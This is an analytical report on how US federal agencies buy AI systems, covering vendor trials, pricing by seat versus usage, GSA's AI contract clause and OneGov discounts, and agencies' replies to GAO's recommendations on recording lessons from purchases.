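Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology said there are no well-defined, universal tests for AI because AI services are so varied and complex. A model that scores well on public benchmarks may still misread a benefits letter, so each agency has to design a test for its own task.

Maven's officials awarded relatively small contracts to several AI vendors and tried out their systems before making larger commitments. This let them judge the systems on their own work rather than on sales demonstrations, and probably strengthened their position in later negotiations, since they had other vendors to turn to. But the agency also pays for trials of systems it won't use. Three trials at $100,000 each would add 3% to the cost of a $10 million purchase but double the cost of a $300,000 one.

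The Army also began Project Linchpin with a small commitment. Its first award, for research, was worth at most $2 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Army awards Booz Allen, Red Hat $2M Project Linchpin artificial intelligence contract*.

GSA is likewise comparing models for USAi before it awards multi-year contracts, and it designed the platform so that other agencies could compare models before buying. At launch, GSA promised tools for measuring each system's performance and finding its strengths and limitations. If one agency shared the results of a careful comparison, dozens of others could avoid repeating the work.

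Besides the score, the record would have to identify the task, the model version, the date and the price, and describe how staff marked the answers. Agencies would also have to protect the questions, because a vendor that obtained them could train its model to pass. They could share the method and results widely but keep the questions to a small group.

GSA officials told GAO that high-impact uses need additional testing and continued monitoring. A general comparison on USAi could help VA decide which models to consider for assessing claims, but VA would still have to check how the chosen model treated real veterans' cases.

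The Air Force released NIPRGPT in 2024 as an experiment to see how people across DOD would use generative AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the findings were "foundational in shaping future requirements" and in setting limits on use. The trial also led to a disagreement that an accuracy test would not have revealed, when the Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over concerns about cybersecurity and data governance.

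If the spokesperson is right, DOD passed on lessons from an AI purchase without a formal process for collecting them. But the spokesperson named no requirement that had changed as a result. An agency outside DOD planning its own chatbot could not tell from the statement what the Air Force had learned, or how the two services might have settled their dispute before launch.

### Price

Project Linchpin's officials told GAO that government buyers often count only the cost of training an AI model and overlook the infrastructure that keeps it running. Agencies pay for cloud services and computing power for as long as people use the system, and the bill depends on how heavily they use it. Officials used to buying hardware find these costs hard to predict, so an agency may buy a system it cannot afford to keep.

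Costs also differ between agencies. James Mazol, DOD's deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said in September 2026 that the department cannot train a model on classified data in commercial data centres. The secure computing it needs is "very expensive" (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A civilian agency's running costs would therefore be a poor guide to those of a classified system, and vice versa.

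*Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances* (Minadeo, 2025) reports that the Army planned to rename Linchpin and bring it under its much larger next-generation command and control network. In a separate review of that network, GAO found that the Army had "limited visibility into long-term costs". The Army has requested $3.78 billion for the network and related work in fiscal year 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Army unveils sweeping XM30 push, $4B bet on NGC2*.

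AI accounts for only part of that money, which also pays for communications equipment and other infrastructure. Even so, some Army officials understood the danger of ignoring later costs, and the Army was folding their project into a larger programme that had not worked out its own. Even with the warning written down, someone with authority over the larger programme would have had to ask for an estimate.

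Maven officials say they have studied AI costs over time to prepare a full estimate that includes the cost of maintaining the system. Such an estimate needs an assumption about growth, because the Maven Smart System's contracts have expanded since the first award. *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) lists a five-year, $480 million contract in 2024, an expansion of roughly $100 million later that year, and a modification worth up to $795 million in 2025. Together these could total about $1.4 billion, nearly three times the first contract.

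The number of users grew even faster, from more than 20,000 in May 2025 (Vincent 2025) to over 100,000 by September 2026, according to Harper. The contract figures are ceilings, not actual spending, so they cannot give a cost per user. An agency with a popular pilot could still learn from a record comparing DOD's forecasts of use with actual use.

### A fee for every vehicle

The Army's Cyclops system is meant to improve targeting for the XM-30, a new infantry combat vehicle. One proposal included a licence fee of about $300,000 per vehicle per year. GAO reports that the fees would have cost more than $500 million a year, on top of the price of the vehicles, and that the Army rejected the proposal.

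GAO does not give the number of vehicles, but the two figures imply it:

$500,000,000 ÷ $300,000 ≈ 1,667

The $500 million total therefore assumes a fleet of more than 1,660 vehicles. In its budget documents, the Army plans for only 108 by fiscal year 2031, according to Breaking Defense. At the same price, licences for those 108 would cost $32.4 million a year.

The Army still had good reason to object. The Bradley, which the XM-30 is to replace, has been in service since 1981. Over 30 years, an annual fee of $300,000 would come to $9 million per vehicle, before any price rises. The Army has asked for $547 million to buy the first 19 XM-30s, or about $29 million each, so the licence for one piece of software would add almost a third to the purchase price. Later vehicles will probably cost less, which would make the licence larger relative to the purchase price.

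Other buyers would need to know what the $300,000 covered, because a fee that included regular retraining and technical support would be easier to justify than one that only licensed finished software. They would also want to know whether the price per vehicle fell as the fleet grew. The Army is looking for more affordable ways to license the software, and a record of the offers it received would help any agency that puts AI into many vehicles or devices.

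The XM-30's future is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* (2026) reports that Army leaders declined in February to approve the programme for its next formal stage, so that they could still rework it. Two companies delivered their first prototypes around the start of September, and soldiers were due to test them in the autumn. A buyer in this position should ask for prices at several fleet sizes, because the number it buys may differ greatly from its plans.

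The vehicle's design might also help the Army negotiate. The Army intends to own the technical standard for connecting the vehicle's parts, which should make it easier to replace one company's software with another's. A vendor that knows the Army can switch is less able to charge an exorbitant fee.

### Paying by seat or by use

GSA chose to pay for USAi by usage because it did not expect most employees to use the platform much. Whether this is cheaper than buying a licence for each employee depends on how much they use it.

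In an invented example, a vendor offers an agency its chatbot for $20 per seat per month or five cents per request. At five cents each, 400 requests cost $20, so a seat is cheaper for an employee who makes more than 400 requests a month, or about 20 every working day. Paying per request is cheaper for anyone who makes fewer.

Suppose 1,000 employees make 600 requests a month each, 3,000 make 40 each, and the remaining 6,000 never use the chatbot. The agency's employees then make 720,000 requests a month in total.

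| Way of paying | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Seats for all 10,000 employees | $200,000 |
| Seats for the 4,000 who use the chatbot | $80,000 |
| Payment by use for everyone | $36,000 |
| Seats for the 1,000 heavy users, payment by use for the others | $26,000 |

Paying by use costs less than a fifth as much as buying seats for everyone. The mixed arrangement costs even less, if the vendor allows it, but the agency has to know who its heavy users are. It could find out by paying by use at first and checking the records after a few months.

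The cheaper option can change if employees use AI more. Employees in the example average 72 requests a month. If that average rose above 400, seats for everyone would cost less than paying by use. This is quite possible if staff start giving work to AI agents, which can make many requests to complete one task. Paying by use also makes the bill harder to forecast, so an agency with a fixed budget would want a spending limit in the contract.

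GSA also structured USAi's prices to reflect the complexity of the work. According to GAO, this is meant to keep agencies from overpaying for simple prompts. In the example, using a cheaper model for half the requests, at one cent each, would cut the usage bill from $36,000 to $21,600.

USAi's price has changed since GAO described it. GSA launched the platform for free, but Nextgov's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026) reported in April that agencies would soon have to pay. FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* gives the new price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". According to USAi's website, the free trial has ended and GSA is still setting the rates.

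A platform fee could make paying by use more expensive than buying seats, even for an agency whose staff use the service only a little. In the invented example, a fee of $50,000 a month would raise the cost of paying by use to $86,000, more than the cost of seats for the 4,000 users. GSA has other offers without such a fee, including one for ChatGPT since September 2026. FedScoop reports that OpenAI also waived a licence fee of $15 per user per month, which would have come to $150,000 a month for 10,000 employees.

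GSA's reasoning about light users was sound, but USAi does not yet provide evidence that paying by use saves agencies money. To find out, GSA could charge agencies for a year or so, then compare what they paid with what they would have paid for seats. MeriTalk reports that GSA has been working with agencies to decide how to charge them, so GSA may already be collecting some of the usage data needed for this comparison.

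### What another agency could reuse

Terms for ordinary commercial chatbots, such as USAi's limits on vendors' access to conversations, are probably the easiest to reuse. A requirement for a working export tool would suit almost any system in which people store their work. Any agency can also use the break-even calculation for seats, but it has to enter its own prices and levels of use.

Legal differences make other lessons harder to transfer. DOD has its own supplement to the FAR, with additional rules on intellectual property, so a data-rights clause from Maven might refer to rules that do not apply to VA. DOD can also use other transaction agreements, which DHS could not sign after its authority lapsed. A lesson from one of these agreements might still help DHS decide what to ask a vendor for, but a DHS contracting officer would have to write it into a different kind of contract.

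An agency's size affects what it can afford and what terms vendors will accept. Maven's specialist teams and paid trials make sense for a programme that may spend hundreds of millions of dollars. A small agency buying a $300,000 system would do better to use test results from GSA or a larger department. It also has less influence over vendors. A vendor might accept an unusual clause to win business from the Army but refuse it for a sale of a few hundred seats.

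An agency's mission determines which mistakes it can tolerate. Maven proposes military targets, Automated Decision Support affects whether veterans receive benefits, and USAi mostly helps staff with administrative work. An error rate that is acceptable in a first draft of a memo could be disastrous in targeting or benefits decisions. VA could compare vendors the way Maven's officials do, but it would have to set its own standard for passing.

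Purchases also differ in urgency. DOD accepted vague contracts in 2017 to get Maven started quickly, and FEMA accepted limited testing terms to meet its deadlines. Another agency can judge whether to do the same only if the record includes the likely consequences of a delay. A note on FEMA's choice should include the deadline and what would have happened to the communities if FEMA had missed it.

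## Standard contract terms and central purchasing as ways to share experience

Standard contract terms can let a buyer benefit from a lesson without reading it. For example, the Air Force closed NIPRGPT without an export tool. If GSA puts a right to export data into the contracts that other agencies order from, every agency that later orders from them has that right, even if its buyers have never heard of NIPRGPT. A note in the repository would help only the buyers who found it. A government-wide deal can also pass on a good price to later buyers.

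Officials told GAO that they wanted contract terms that other agencies had already vetted. GSA now has a standard clause for buying large language models, which took effect in October 2026, and central deals with AI companies under its OneGov programme. GSA intends the clause and the deals to work together. MeriTalk reports that Jeff Koses, GSA's senior procurement executive, described standard AI terms as the next step in supporting OneGov deals over the long term.

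### Three versions of GSA's AI clause

GSA published the first draft of the clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March 2026 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). It covered every kind of AI and set strict terms for vendors. They could use only American AI, with no components made or controlled by foreign entities. They had to license their systems for "any lawful Government purpose", and a system could not refuse a request because of the vendor's own policies.

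The licence term was contentious because of DOD's dispute with Anthropic. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the dispute reportedly began when DOD insisted on using the company's model for "all lawful purposes". GSA's draft would have put much the same demand into contracts across the government.

GSA accepted comments until 3 April but told vendors it would not formally respond to them. On 17 June it published a second draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. This version covered only large language models that process government data. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the draft's narrower licence and the replacement of the ban on foreign AI with risk-based screening. The draft also gave vendors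 some protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix a problem before the agency terminated the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

GSA issued the final version around 1 October as a class deviation, which is an authorized departure from the procurement regulations for a whole category of purchases rather than a single one. GSA can issue a class deviation without first completing formal rulemaking, and it stays in force until GSA rescinds it or makes it part of the regulation.

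Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and they have had to include it in new contracts for language models since 19 October. Adding it to existing ones is optional. GSA planned to put the clause into its Federal Supply Schedule on 6 November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment is to follow, but GSA had not set dates for it when it issued the deviation.

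### What the final clause requires

| Subject | First draft (March) | Second draft (June) | Final clause (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI | Language models that process government data | Language models the government is buying, including those in document and productivity tools |
| Model origin | American AI only | Screening for foreign control, based on risk | Contractors need not pass foreign-control duties on to fully open models or open-source components |
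| Bias | Systems must be truthful and politically neutral | Still refers to "unbiased AI principles" and bars partisan judgments | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Other companies in the supply chain | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Duties depend on a company's role | Duties apply to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |

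The clause treats both what an agency submits to a model and what the model produces as government data. Both drafts barred vendors from training models on that data, and Will reports no change to the ban in the final version. Cloud hosts and support companies may access government data only as far as the contract work requires.

The final version also has a new category, "government usage context", which covers records that reveal how the government works or that reasonably support an inference about its non-public activities, even if no single record does so alone. For example, a vendor's logs might contain none of an agency's documents, but a competitor or a foreign government could still learn something from them if one office suddenly started asking thousands of questions about a foreign port.

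Vendors must tell the contracting officer within 72 hours about a material violation of the clause. They have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safety guardrails or makes the model perform worse. Agencies can also run their own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else they choose. If the vendor's standard terms of service conflict with the clause, the clause prevails.

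An agency that terminates a contract for cause can charge the vendor the cost of shutting down the system, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. The first draft did not limit this charge.

Most of the changes made the clause easier on vendors, but the one on suspension made it stricter. An agency may now stop using a model at any time, whether or not the vendor has fixed the model's performance problems.

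### Objections, praise and GSA's answer

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Nvidia and Microsoft, which hold different positions in the market, were particularly worried about open models and third-party models.

Nvidia argued that a company that publishes an open model may never see government data and so cannot carry out duties to protect them. It said that if the duties applied anyway, agencies would in practice lose access to open models. Palantir, which builds platforms that run other companies' models, argued that a platform provider should not be responsible for a model it does not control. It asked GSA to withdraw the clause and said GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule.

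The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a vendors' group, similarly said that its members cannot guarantee that someone else's model is neutral or stop a commercial AI provider from having its staff review conversations. Some companies warned that they might sell to the government outside GSA's contracts, which would leave agencies with fewer vendors to choose from when they buy through GSA.

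These objections are strongest where the clause would require the impossible. For example, a hypothetical company might sell an agency a document assistant that runs an open model on the company's own servers, so the model's publisher never receives the agency's documents. The June draft could still have made the publisher responsible as the model's developer, but the final clause would not, because the publisher handles no government data. This change largely gives Nvidia what it asked for.

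"Fully open" models are exempt from the foreign-control duties. A model counts as fully open only if its publisher releases the code and training data as well as the weights, the numbers that determine the model's output. Many publishers release only the weights, so their models do not qualify.

Palantir gained less, because the company selling the assistant would still be responsible for compliance and would have to use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors. It makes sense to give the seller this duty, since the agency has a contract with the seller and usually none with the model's developer. Palantir's argument about authority is also weaker than it looks, because the clause formally applies only to GSA's own contracts. But so many agencies order from those contracts that the clause affects much more than GSA.

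The final version got a warmer response. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) takes its title from Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, who was glad that GSA had cut most references to "unbiased AI principles". In July she had proposed a test for usage data that closely resembles the one GSA adopted. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final terms a significant improvement.

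Both the Center and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, still had reservations. GSA removed the list of political principles, but agencies may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", which the clause does not define. Corynne McSherry, the Foundation's legal director, worried that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content they disliked. GSA could not have removed the subject entirely, because an executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow the principles.

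GSA said it had used the comments to cut duplicated paperwork, clarify duties and make the terms more workable for commercial companies. The changes support this claim, but GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line explanation of them. Contracting officers can therefore see what the clause requires, but not which earlier wording failed or why.

### How much of GAO's list the clause settles

The clause helps most with rights over data and intellectual property, one of GAO's six problem areas. An agency that orders a chatbot no longer has to work out who owns the conversations or whether the vendor may train on them. The first draft also required vendors to provide tools that NIPRGPT's users lacked, for exporting conversations and uploaded files in formats that another system could read.

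The clause gives agencies the right to test AI tools but not the means to do it. Under the clause, FEMA could run automated tests on a tool like its disaster planner, but it would still have to decide what makes a good plan for reducing flood damage and how to score one.

Standard terms make it easier to write only those requirements and contract clauses that most purchases share. A standard clause can require every vendor to report a decline in performance, but VA would still need its own requirement for the error rate a benefits office should accept.

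Standard terms could speed up purchases or slow them down. They leave less to negotiate, and any time saved is valuable. In GovCIO's *AI Forces Agencies to Rethink Federal Procurement*, Anil Chaudhry, an AI adviser at the Department of Transportation, says that market research done six months earlier is out of date by the time officials write a contract. But vendors need time to check their subcontractors, and some may avoid GSA's contracts.

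The clause does little to address the shortage of technical experts. Vendors must explain how to configure their systems when compliance depends on the configuration, but someone at the agency still has to judge whether the explanation makes sense. The clause also does very little about price, beyond limiting shutdown costs.

GSA narrowed the clause when it changed the subject from AI to language models. Only four of the 13 purchases GAO studied clearly centre on such models: FEMA's planning tool, GSA's maintenance chatbot, USAi and NIPRGPT. At least five others, including airport face matching and seizure detection, probably fall outside the definition. FEMA's damage assessment tool probably does too, even though standard terms on data could have let FEMA share the results with state partners.

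The clause also applies only to contracts governed by GSA's regulation, so VA's own contract with SoKat and DOD's other transaction agreements would not have contained it.

### OneGov's introductory prices and what replaced them

OneGov deals mainly pass prices on to agencies. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports that Laura Stanton, acting head of GSA's purchasing arm, argued in August that agencies duplicate work, end up with different terms and lose bargaining power when they buy separately.

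In 2025 AI companies offered their products through OneGov for almost nothing. In addition to the three offers below, xAI offered its Grok model for 42 cents.

| Product | Introductory price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | 50% off usage, from 1 October 2026 to 31 December 2028 |
| Claude | $1 per user, extended to 31 October 2026 | 40% off usage |
| Gemini | $0.47 per agency, extended to 15 November 2026 | A further extension |

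By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which gave about 3.4 million people access to AI tools, whether or not they used them.

The offers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were due to end on 30 September 2026. OpenAI reached a new agreement on 10 September, which *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) describes as a change to consumption-based pricing. Anthropic extended its old offer by a month and then followed OpenAI's approach. Google extended its offer twice, most recently in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*).

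OpenAI's agreement has no minimum order and is open to state, local and tribal governments as well as federal agencies. Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes GSA's documents, lists other terms that could help later buyers. OpenAI must give GSA data on use and savings, and they will review progress after a year. The agreement also includes "most-favored pricing protections", which generally mean that a vendor may not offer comparable customers a better price. GSA's AI terms and conditions are part of the deal, so an agency that orders ChatGPT gets the standard protections along with the discount.

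In October, GSA also signed its first direct OneGov contract with a small business, a Maryland company called (US)AI, according to *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026). The company is separate from USAi, GSA's own platform.

### What the savings figure measures

GSA says OneGov saved $1.1 billion in its first year. By August 2026 the figure was about $1.62 billion, and about $1.4 billion of that (86%) came from the temporary discounts on AI, according to Washington Technology's *OneGov savings balloon to over $1.6B* (2026).

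GSA calculates savings by subtracting the price paid from the vendor's commercial list price and multiplying the difference by the quantity bought, according to a GSA spokesperson in Washington Technology's *GSA hits one-year mark for OneGov* (2026). Where GSA lacks transaction data, it adds savings that vendors report.

This method measures discounts, and a discount equals a saving only if the agency would otherwise have paid the list price for the same quantity. Suppose an agency pays $1 for a year's access to a chatbot for its 10,000 employees. If the list price is $20 per person per month, and GSA counts everyone with access, the calculated saving is almost $2.4 million. But if only 4,000 employees use the chatbot, the agency might otherwise have bought just 4,000 seats, for $960,000. It might also have negotiated a discount or bought nothing.

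The total could also leave out some benefits. Birgit Smeltzer, who directs GSA's Office of IT Products, said that agencies may have used OneGov prices to bargain for discounts on their own contracts, and that GSA would not necessarily count those discounts. Nobody has published an estimate of their size.

The underlying data are another weakness. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *The Processes FAS Uses to Ensure It Awards and Collects Accurate Product* (August 2026) judged GSA's methods for getting accurate product data ineffective and noted that earlier audits had found wrong part numbers in GSA's transaction reports. GSA also uses transaction reports to estimate OneGov savings. The report did not examine OneGov itself, so its findings justify caution about the savings total but do not show that it is wrong.

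For these reasons, $1.62 billion is best read as the list value of the discounts agencies received. Without OneGov, agencies would probably have spent much less than that.

### Whether cheap offers trap the buyer

Tillipman argued in March 2026 that the introductory prices hid the real costs, which agencies would face once employees depended on the tools. The danger she described comes mostly from habit, since employees build up projects, saved instructions and ways of working around one chatbot and would rather not start again. She also pointed to a warning in the FAR about vendors who bid below cost to win business and recover the money later. She advised agencies to settle renewal terms, and prepare to walk away, before the introductory prices ended.

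ProPublica compares the offers with an earlier one from Microsoft. After a series of cyberattacks on the government in the early 2020s, Microsoft promised $150 million in technical services and a free security upgrade. Switching to a competitor after installing the upgrade would have been costly and disruptive, so agencies had little choice but to pay higher subscription fees when the free period ended. A former Microsoft salesperson told ProPublica that the plan had succeeded "beyond what any of us could have imagined". Microsoft replied that its only goal had been to help the government defend itself against foreign attackers, as the administration had urgently asked.

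The comparison shows how a free offer can lead to a large bill, but it fits chatbots less closely. A security system is part of an agency's infrastructure, whereas an employee can use two chatbots in the same afternoon. OneGov also offers several competing models, and the new OpenAI and Anthropic agreements require no minimum spending, so an agency that dislikes the price of one model can send its next request to another.

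Dependence is more serious when an agency builds a model into a larger system, as DOD found when it could not quickly replace Claude in Maven. Cheap trials may also lead to larger commitments. FedScoop reports that the Department of Transportation signed a five-year, $89 million contract for Google Workspace, and that executives at Google and its reseller Carahsoft said savings from the OneGov deal made it possible. The department may well have got good value, but it will also find it harder to leave Google.

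The renewals partly contradict Tillipman's prediction that agencies' bargaining power would not survive the introductory period. GSA still obtained large discounts, but the cost to agencies rose sharply. With a 50% discount, an agency whose use would cost $36,000 a month at list prices would pay $18,000 a month, or $216,000 a year, compared with $1 under the old offer.

GSA's Smeltzer said in August that prices would eventually rise but that the offers had already been valuable to agencies. Greg Barbaccia, then the Federal Chief Information Officer, had predicted in December 2025 that vendors would base renewal prices on usage during the introductory period, which he thought would make those prices more transparent. Both points are reasonable, since a year of nearly free use is worth having and an agency can use its usage records to estimate how much it needs to buy.

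The analyst firm Gartner says usage bills are hard to forecast because vendors are not transparent about how they count and bill for consumption, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). GSA advises agencies to set usage limits and check consumption reports regularly.

### Clauses, deals and recorded lessons compared

Clauses and central deals reach more buyers than recorded lessons do because they require less effort from the buyer. GSA's contracting officers must include the clause whether or not they know why it exists, and agencies get a OneGov discount just by ordering. A lesson in the repository helps only an official who looks for it, and many NASA managers never looked. But a lesson can cover any kind of AI or agreement, so it could help someone buying face matching software or negotiating an other transaction agreement,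 where GSA's clause does not apply.

Because standard terms apply to many contracts, they can also spread mistakes widely. Read literally, the first draft's ban on foreign components could have excluded much ordinary open-source software from every AI contract that GSA managed. Public comments gave GSA a chance to correct this before it affected anyone. An equally bad suggestion in a repository would probably have misled only a few buyers.

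Recorded lessons can fit a particular mission better than standard terms or central purchasing, since they can explain what happened when one agency used one system for one job. Some officials have worried that OneGov doesn't account for agencies' specific missions, according to FedScoop. GSA's first draft let an agency and its vendor agree on different terms for data, privacy, portability and model changes in an individual order. This flexibility is useful, but an agency needs some experience to know which terms to change.

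A contract clause takes longer to correct than a note. GSA took 227 days to go from its first draft to the date the deviation took effect, and formal rulemaking may take longer. The delay matters less for terms on data ownership than for terms tied to a particular model's abilities. OneGov prices can change whenever a vendor agrees, although OpenAI's current terms run until the end of 2028. An official can correct a note in minutes, but someone has to notice that it is out of date, and NASA let old entries accumulate for years.

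Recorded lessons matter most after failures. A contract clause preserves the remedy but usually omits the failure that prompted it. A buyer who doesn't know what happened to NIPRGPT's users might drop a requirement for an export tool to save money. A price list is even less informative, since it includes today's discount on Claude but not how hard DOD found it to replace Claude in Maven.

The lessons of some failures cannot be written into contract clauses. VA could not have learned in advance from a standard term that SoKat's engine would improve too little on the tools VA already had. The next office could learn how VA made that comparison only from a written account, which a discount does not provide.

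Agencies could record lessons alongside standard terms by attaching a short explanation to each one. The coming rulemaking is a good opportunity to start. Contracting officers will have used the clause in purchases by then, and if they record which terms vendors refused, which caused delays and which proved useful, GSA can revise the clause using evidence from buyers as well as objections from sellers.

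## What the four agencies promised and what they have done

GAO made one recommendation to each of the four agencies. On GAO's recommendations page, the four differ only in which official should change the agency's policies. All four agencies agreed, but only DHS and VA set a date.

| Agency | Official GAO names | Reply | Date promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOD | Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment | Agrees | None |
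| DHS | Under Secretary for Management | Agrees, and will add a section on lessons to its AI procurement guide | 31 July 2026 |
| GSA | Chief Acquisition Officer | Agrees, and "has a plan" | None |
| VA | Principal Executive Director, Office of Acquisition, Logistics, and Construction | Agrees, and will identify a process and then update its policies | 1 August 2026 |

Each recommendation asks the agency to set up a process for collecting lessons from AI purchases and to require officials to collect them, including good practice on contract clauses. Officials should then submit the lessons to the repository that GSA manages, so that other agencies can apply them.

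An agency could do one of these without the others. It could have a process but no requirement, such as a blank form on an internal website that nobody has to fill in. It could require officials to record lessons but provide no form or deadline, so they have to guess what to do. It could also build an excellent internal library that helps only its own buyers.

### How GAO closes a recommendation

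An agency may have already acted on an open recommendation, because GAO may still be confirming what the agency did. In a review of its recommendations to DOD, GAO explained that it closes a recommendation as implemented when the agency has carried it out in full or met its intent without following it exactly. GAO closes it as not implemented when the agency does not intend to act or the recommendation no longer applies. GAO (2009) told Congress that it checks each recommendation to DOD at least once a year.

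Agencies may decline to act on GAO's recommendations, according to *Implementing GAO Recommendations and Audit Follow-up*. GAO's *Recommendations* reports that agencies and Congress carry out about 75% of them over four years, so it would not be unusual for recommendations from April 2026 to remain open at the end of the year.

GAO has sometimes accepted a written plan as enough to close a recommendation. In 2022 it asked DOD for guidance that included performance indicators for its AI work. DOD issued a strategy saying it would establish indicators, and later issued guidance on how to develop and assess them. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented. That was reasonable, because GAO had asked only for guidance, but the closure does not show that DOD had measured the performance of its AI work.

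GAO also depends on agencies to supply evidence. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that VA did not engage with GAO's audit of how the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, handled data. VA did cooperate with the audit of AI purchases, so it may well report its progress on collecting lessons. If it does not, GAO may be unable to tell whether anything has changed.

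Agencies must also report on open GAO recommendations in their annual budget documents. GAO's *Audit Recommendations* found that 20 of 24 agencies generally gave the required details for fiscal year 2024. But these reports may omit recent recommendations. *Disclosing Oversight Recommendations*, by the government watchdog POGO, praises a Social Security Administration report that covers recommendations more than a year old. If the four agencies use the same cut-off, their budget documents published in early 2027 will leave out the AI recommendations, and the public may have to wait until 2028 to see them reported.

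### What the replies commit the agencies to

VA made the fullest promise, which covers everything GAO asked for. In its reply to GAO, VA says its acquisition office will work with others to identify processes for collecting lessons. The office will then update its policies to specify what information officials should upload to GSA's repository and when.

DHS promised to add a section on "systematic collection and documentation" of lessons to its guide to buying AI, and to revise other policies as needed. It does not say that the section will be mandatory, so staff may not have to record lessons. DHS also says that staff will share what they learn with other agencies "as appropriate". It mentions GSA's repository in its covering letter, but the action plan does not commit staff to uploading anything.

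DHS was due to finish the guide by 31 July 2026. Web searches on 6 December 2026 found no updated version. DHS may have issued one internally, since the guide is for its own staff. Until DHS or GAO describes the new section, outsiders cannot tell whether it requires officials to record lessons or only advises them to.

GSA does not describe its plan. DOD's reply, dated 13 March, a month after those from DHS and GSA, is one sentence of agreement and contains no plan. GAO's statement that all four agencies "identified plans to address" the recommendations is accurate for DHS and VA, but generous to GSA and unsupported by DOD's letter.

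GAO still listed all four recommendations as open in July 2026. DHS and VA had set later dates, so the open status does not show whether either department kept its promise.

### New policies at GSA, VA and DHS

GAO's finding covers policies in effect in September 2025. GSA (2025) replaced its directive on the use of AI on 4 November 2025. In the new directive's summary of the expectations in federal law and OMB's memoranda, GSA writes that agencies "must also contribute to interagency repositories of best practices and tools". This is firmer than M-25-22, in which OMB wrote "should".

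However, GSA's directive does not require anyone to record lessons from a purchase or send anything to a repository, though it lists duties for the chief AI officer, two oversight bodies, the owners and sponsors of AI systems, and ordinary users.

Some existing duties at GSA come close to collecting lessons. The owner of an AI system must tell GSA's AI Safety Team about significant changes and decommissioning. The team must record its decisions on proposed uses of AI and the reasons for them. GSA could collect lessons by asking owners, in the decommissioning notice, what the next buyer should do differently. This would cover abandoned systems as well as successful ones.

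GSA's compliance plan describes another process that the agency could extend. Whitman writes that if GSA shuts down a high-impact system for breaking its rules, a team will review the effects and identify corrective action, and GSA will communicate the reasons. But such a review would not cover a tool like SoKat's, which VA dropped over its cost.

Whitman also describes informal ways of sharing experience. GSA employees present AI prototypes and lessons at "Friday Demo Days", and the agency uses what it learns from pilots and demonstrations in its OneGov deals. USAi could let agencies exchange lessons if they ask for that feature. These could all help buyers, but none requires officials to record what went wrong with a purchase.

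In the same plan, GSA promised a new AI directive, numbered 2185.2, by 29 December 2025. The plan's web page, last updated in May 2026, still describes that directive as forthcoming. The November directive, numbered 2185.1B, covers much of the same material and may have taken its place.

Three months after the November directive, GSA told GAO that it had a plan to address the recommendation, so it probably did not think the directive had already done so. GSA could also put the requirement somewhere other than the AI directive. GAO addressed the recommendation to the Chief Acquisition Officer, who might prefer to change GSA's general purchasing rules. The lack of a requirement in the AI directive therefore does not prove that GSA has done nothing.

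A list kept by Carahsoft, the technology reseller, dates DHS's AI strategy and compliance plan to 30 September 2025 and VA's to 7 January 2026. These documents do not seem to have been enough, because both departments later told GAO that they still had to write the necessary policy or guidance.

VA intends to learn from its early use of AI. GovCIO's *VA Focuses on High-Impact Use Cases in AI Strategy Update* quotes a plan to let early experiments "inform future standards". If a tool proves useful, VA will add it to its electronic health records and other systems. The experiments should help VA decide which tools to use more widely, but a buyer would also want to know which tools failed, what they cost and which contract terms caused trouble.

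### DOD's unfinished guidance

In 2022, DOD planned a toolkit for AI buyers. It made its Chief Digital and AI Office responsible for the toolkit, and the office was to work with the under secretaries for acquisition and for research. The toolkit was reportedly still unfinished in September 2025. Even after finishing it, DOD will need a way to collect lessons, or the standard clauses will gradually go out of date.

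In June 2023 GAO reported that DOD had no department-wide guidance on buying AI and no timeline for writing any. Military officials said such guidance would be helpful. GAO had asked 13 private companies how they bought AI successfully, and it recommended that DOD use their experience where appropriate. DOD agreed and later said it would publish an instruction by September 2024.

GAO still listed that recommendation as open on 7 April 2026, a year and a half after the promised date. It had also recommended that the Army, Navy and Air Force write their own guidance once DOD had issued the department-wide version, and those three recommendations were open too. The Air Force had expected to finish by January 2026, but its plan depended on DOD acting first.

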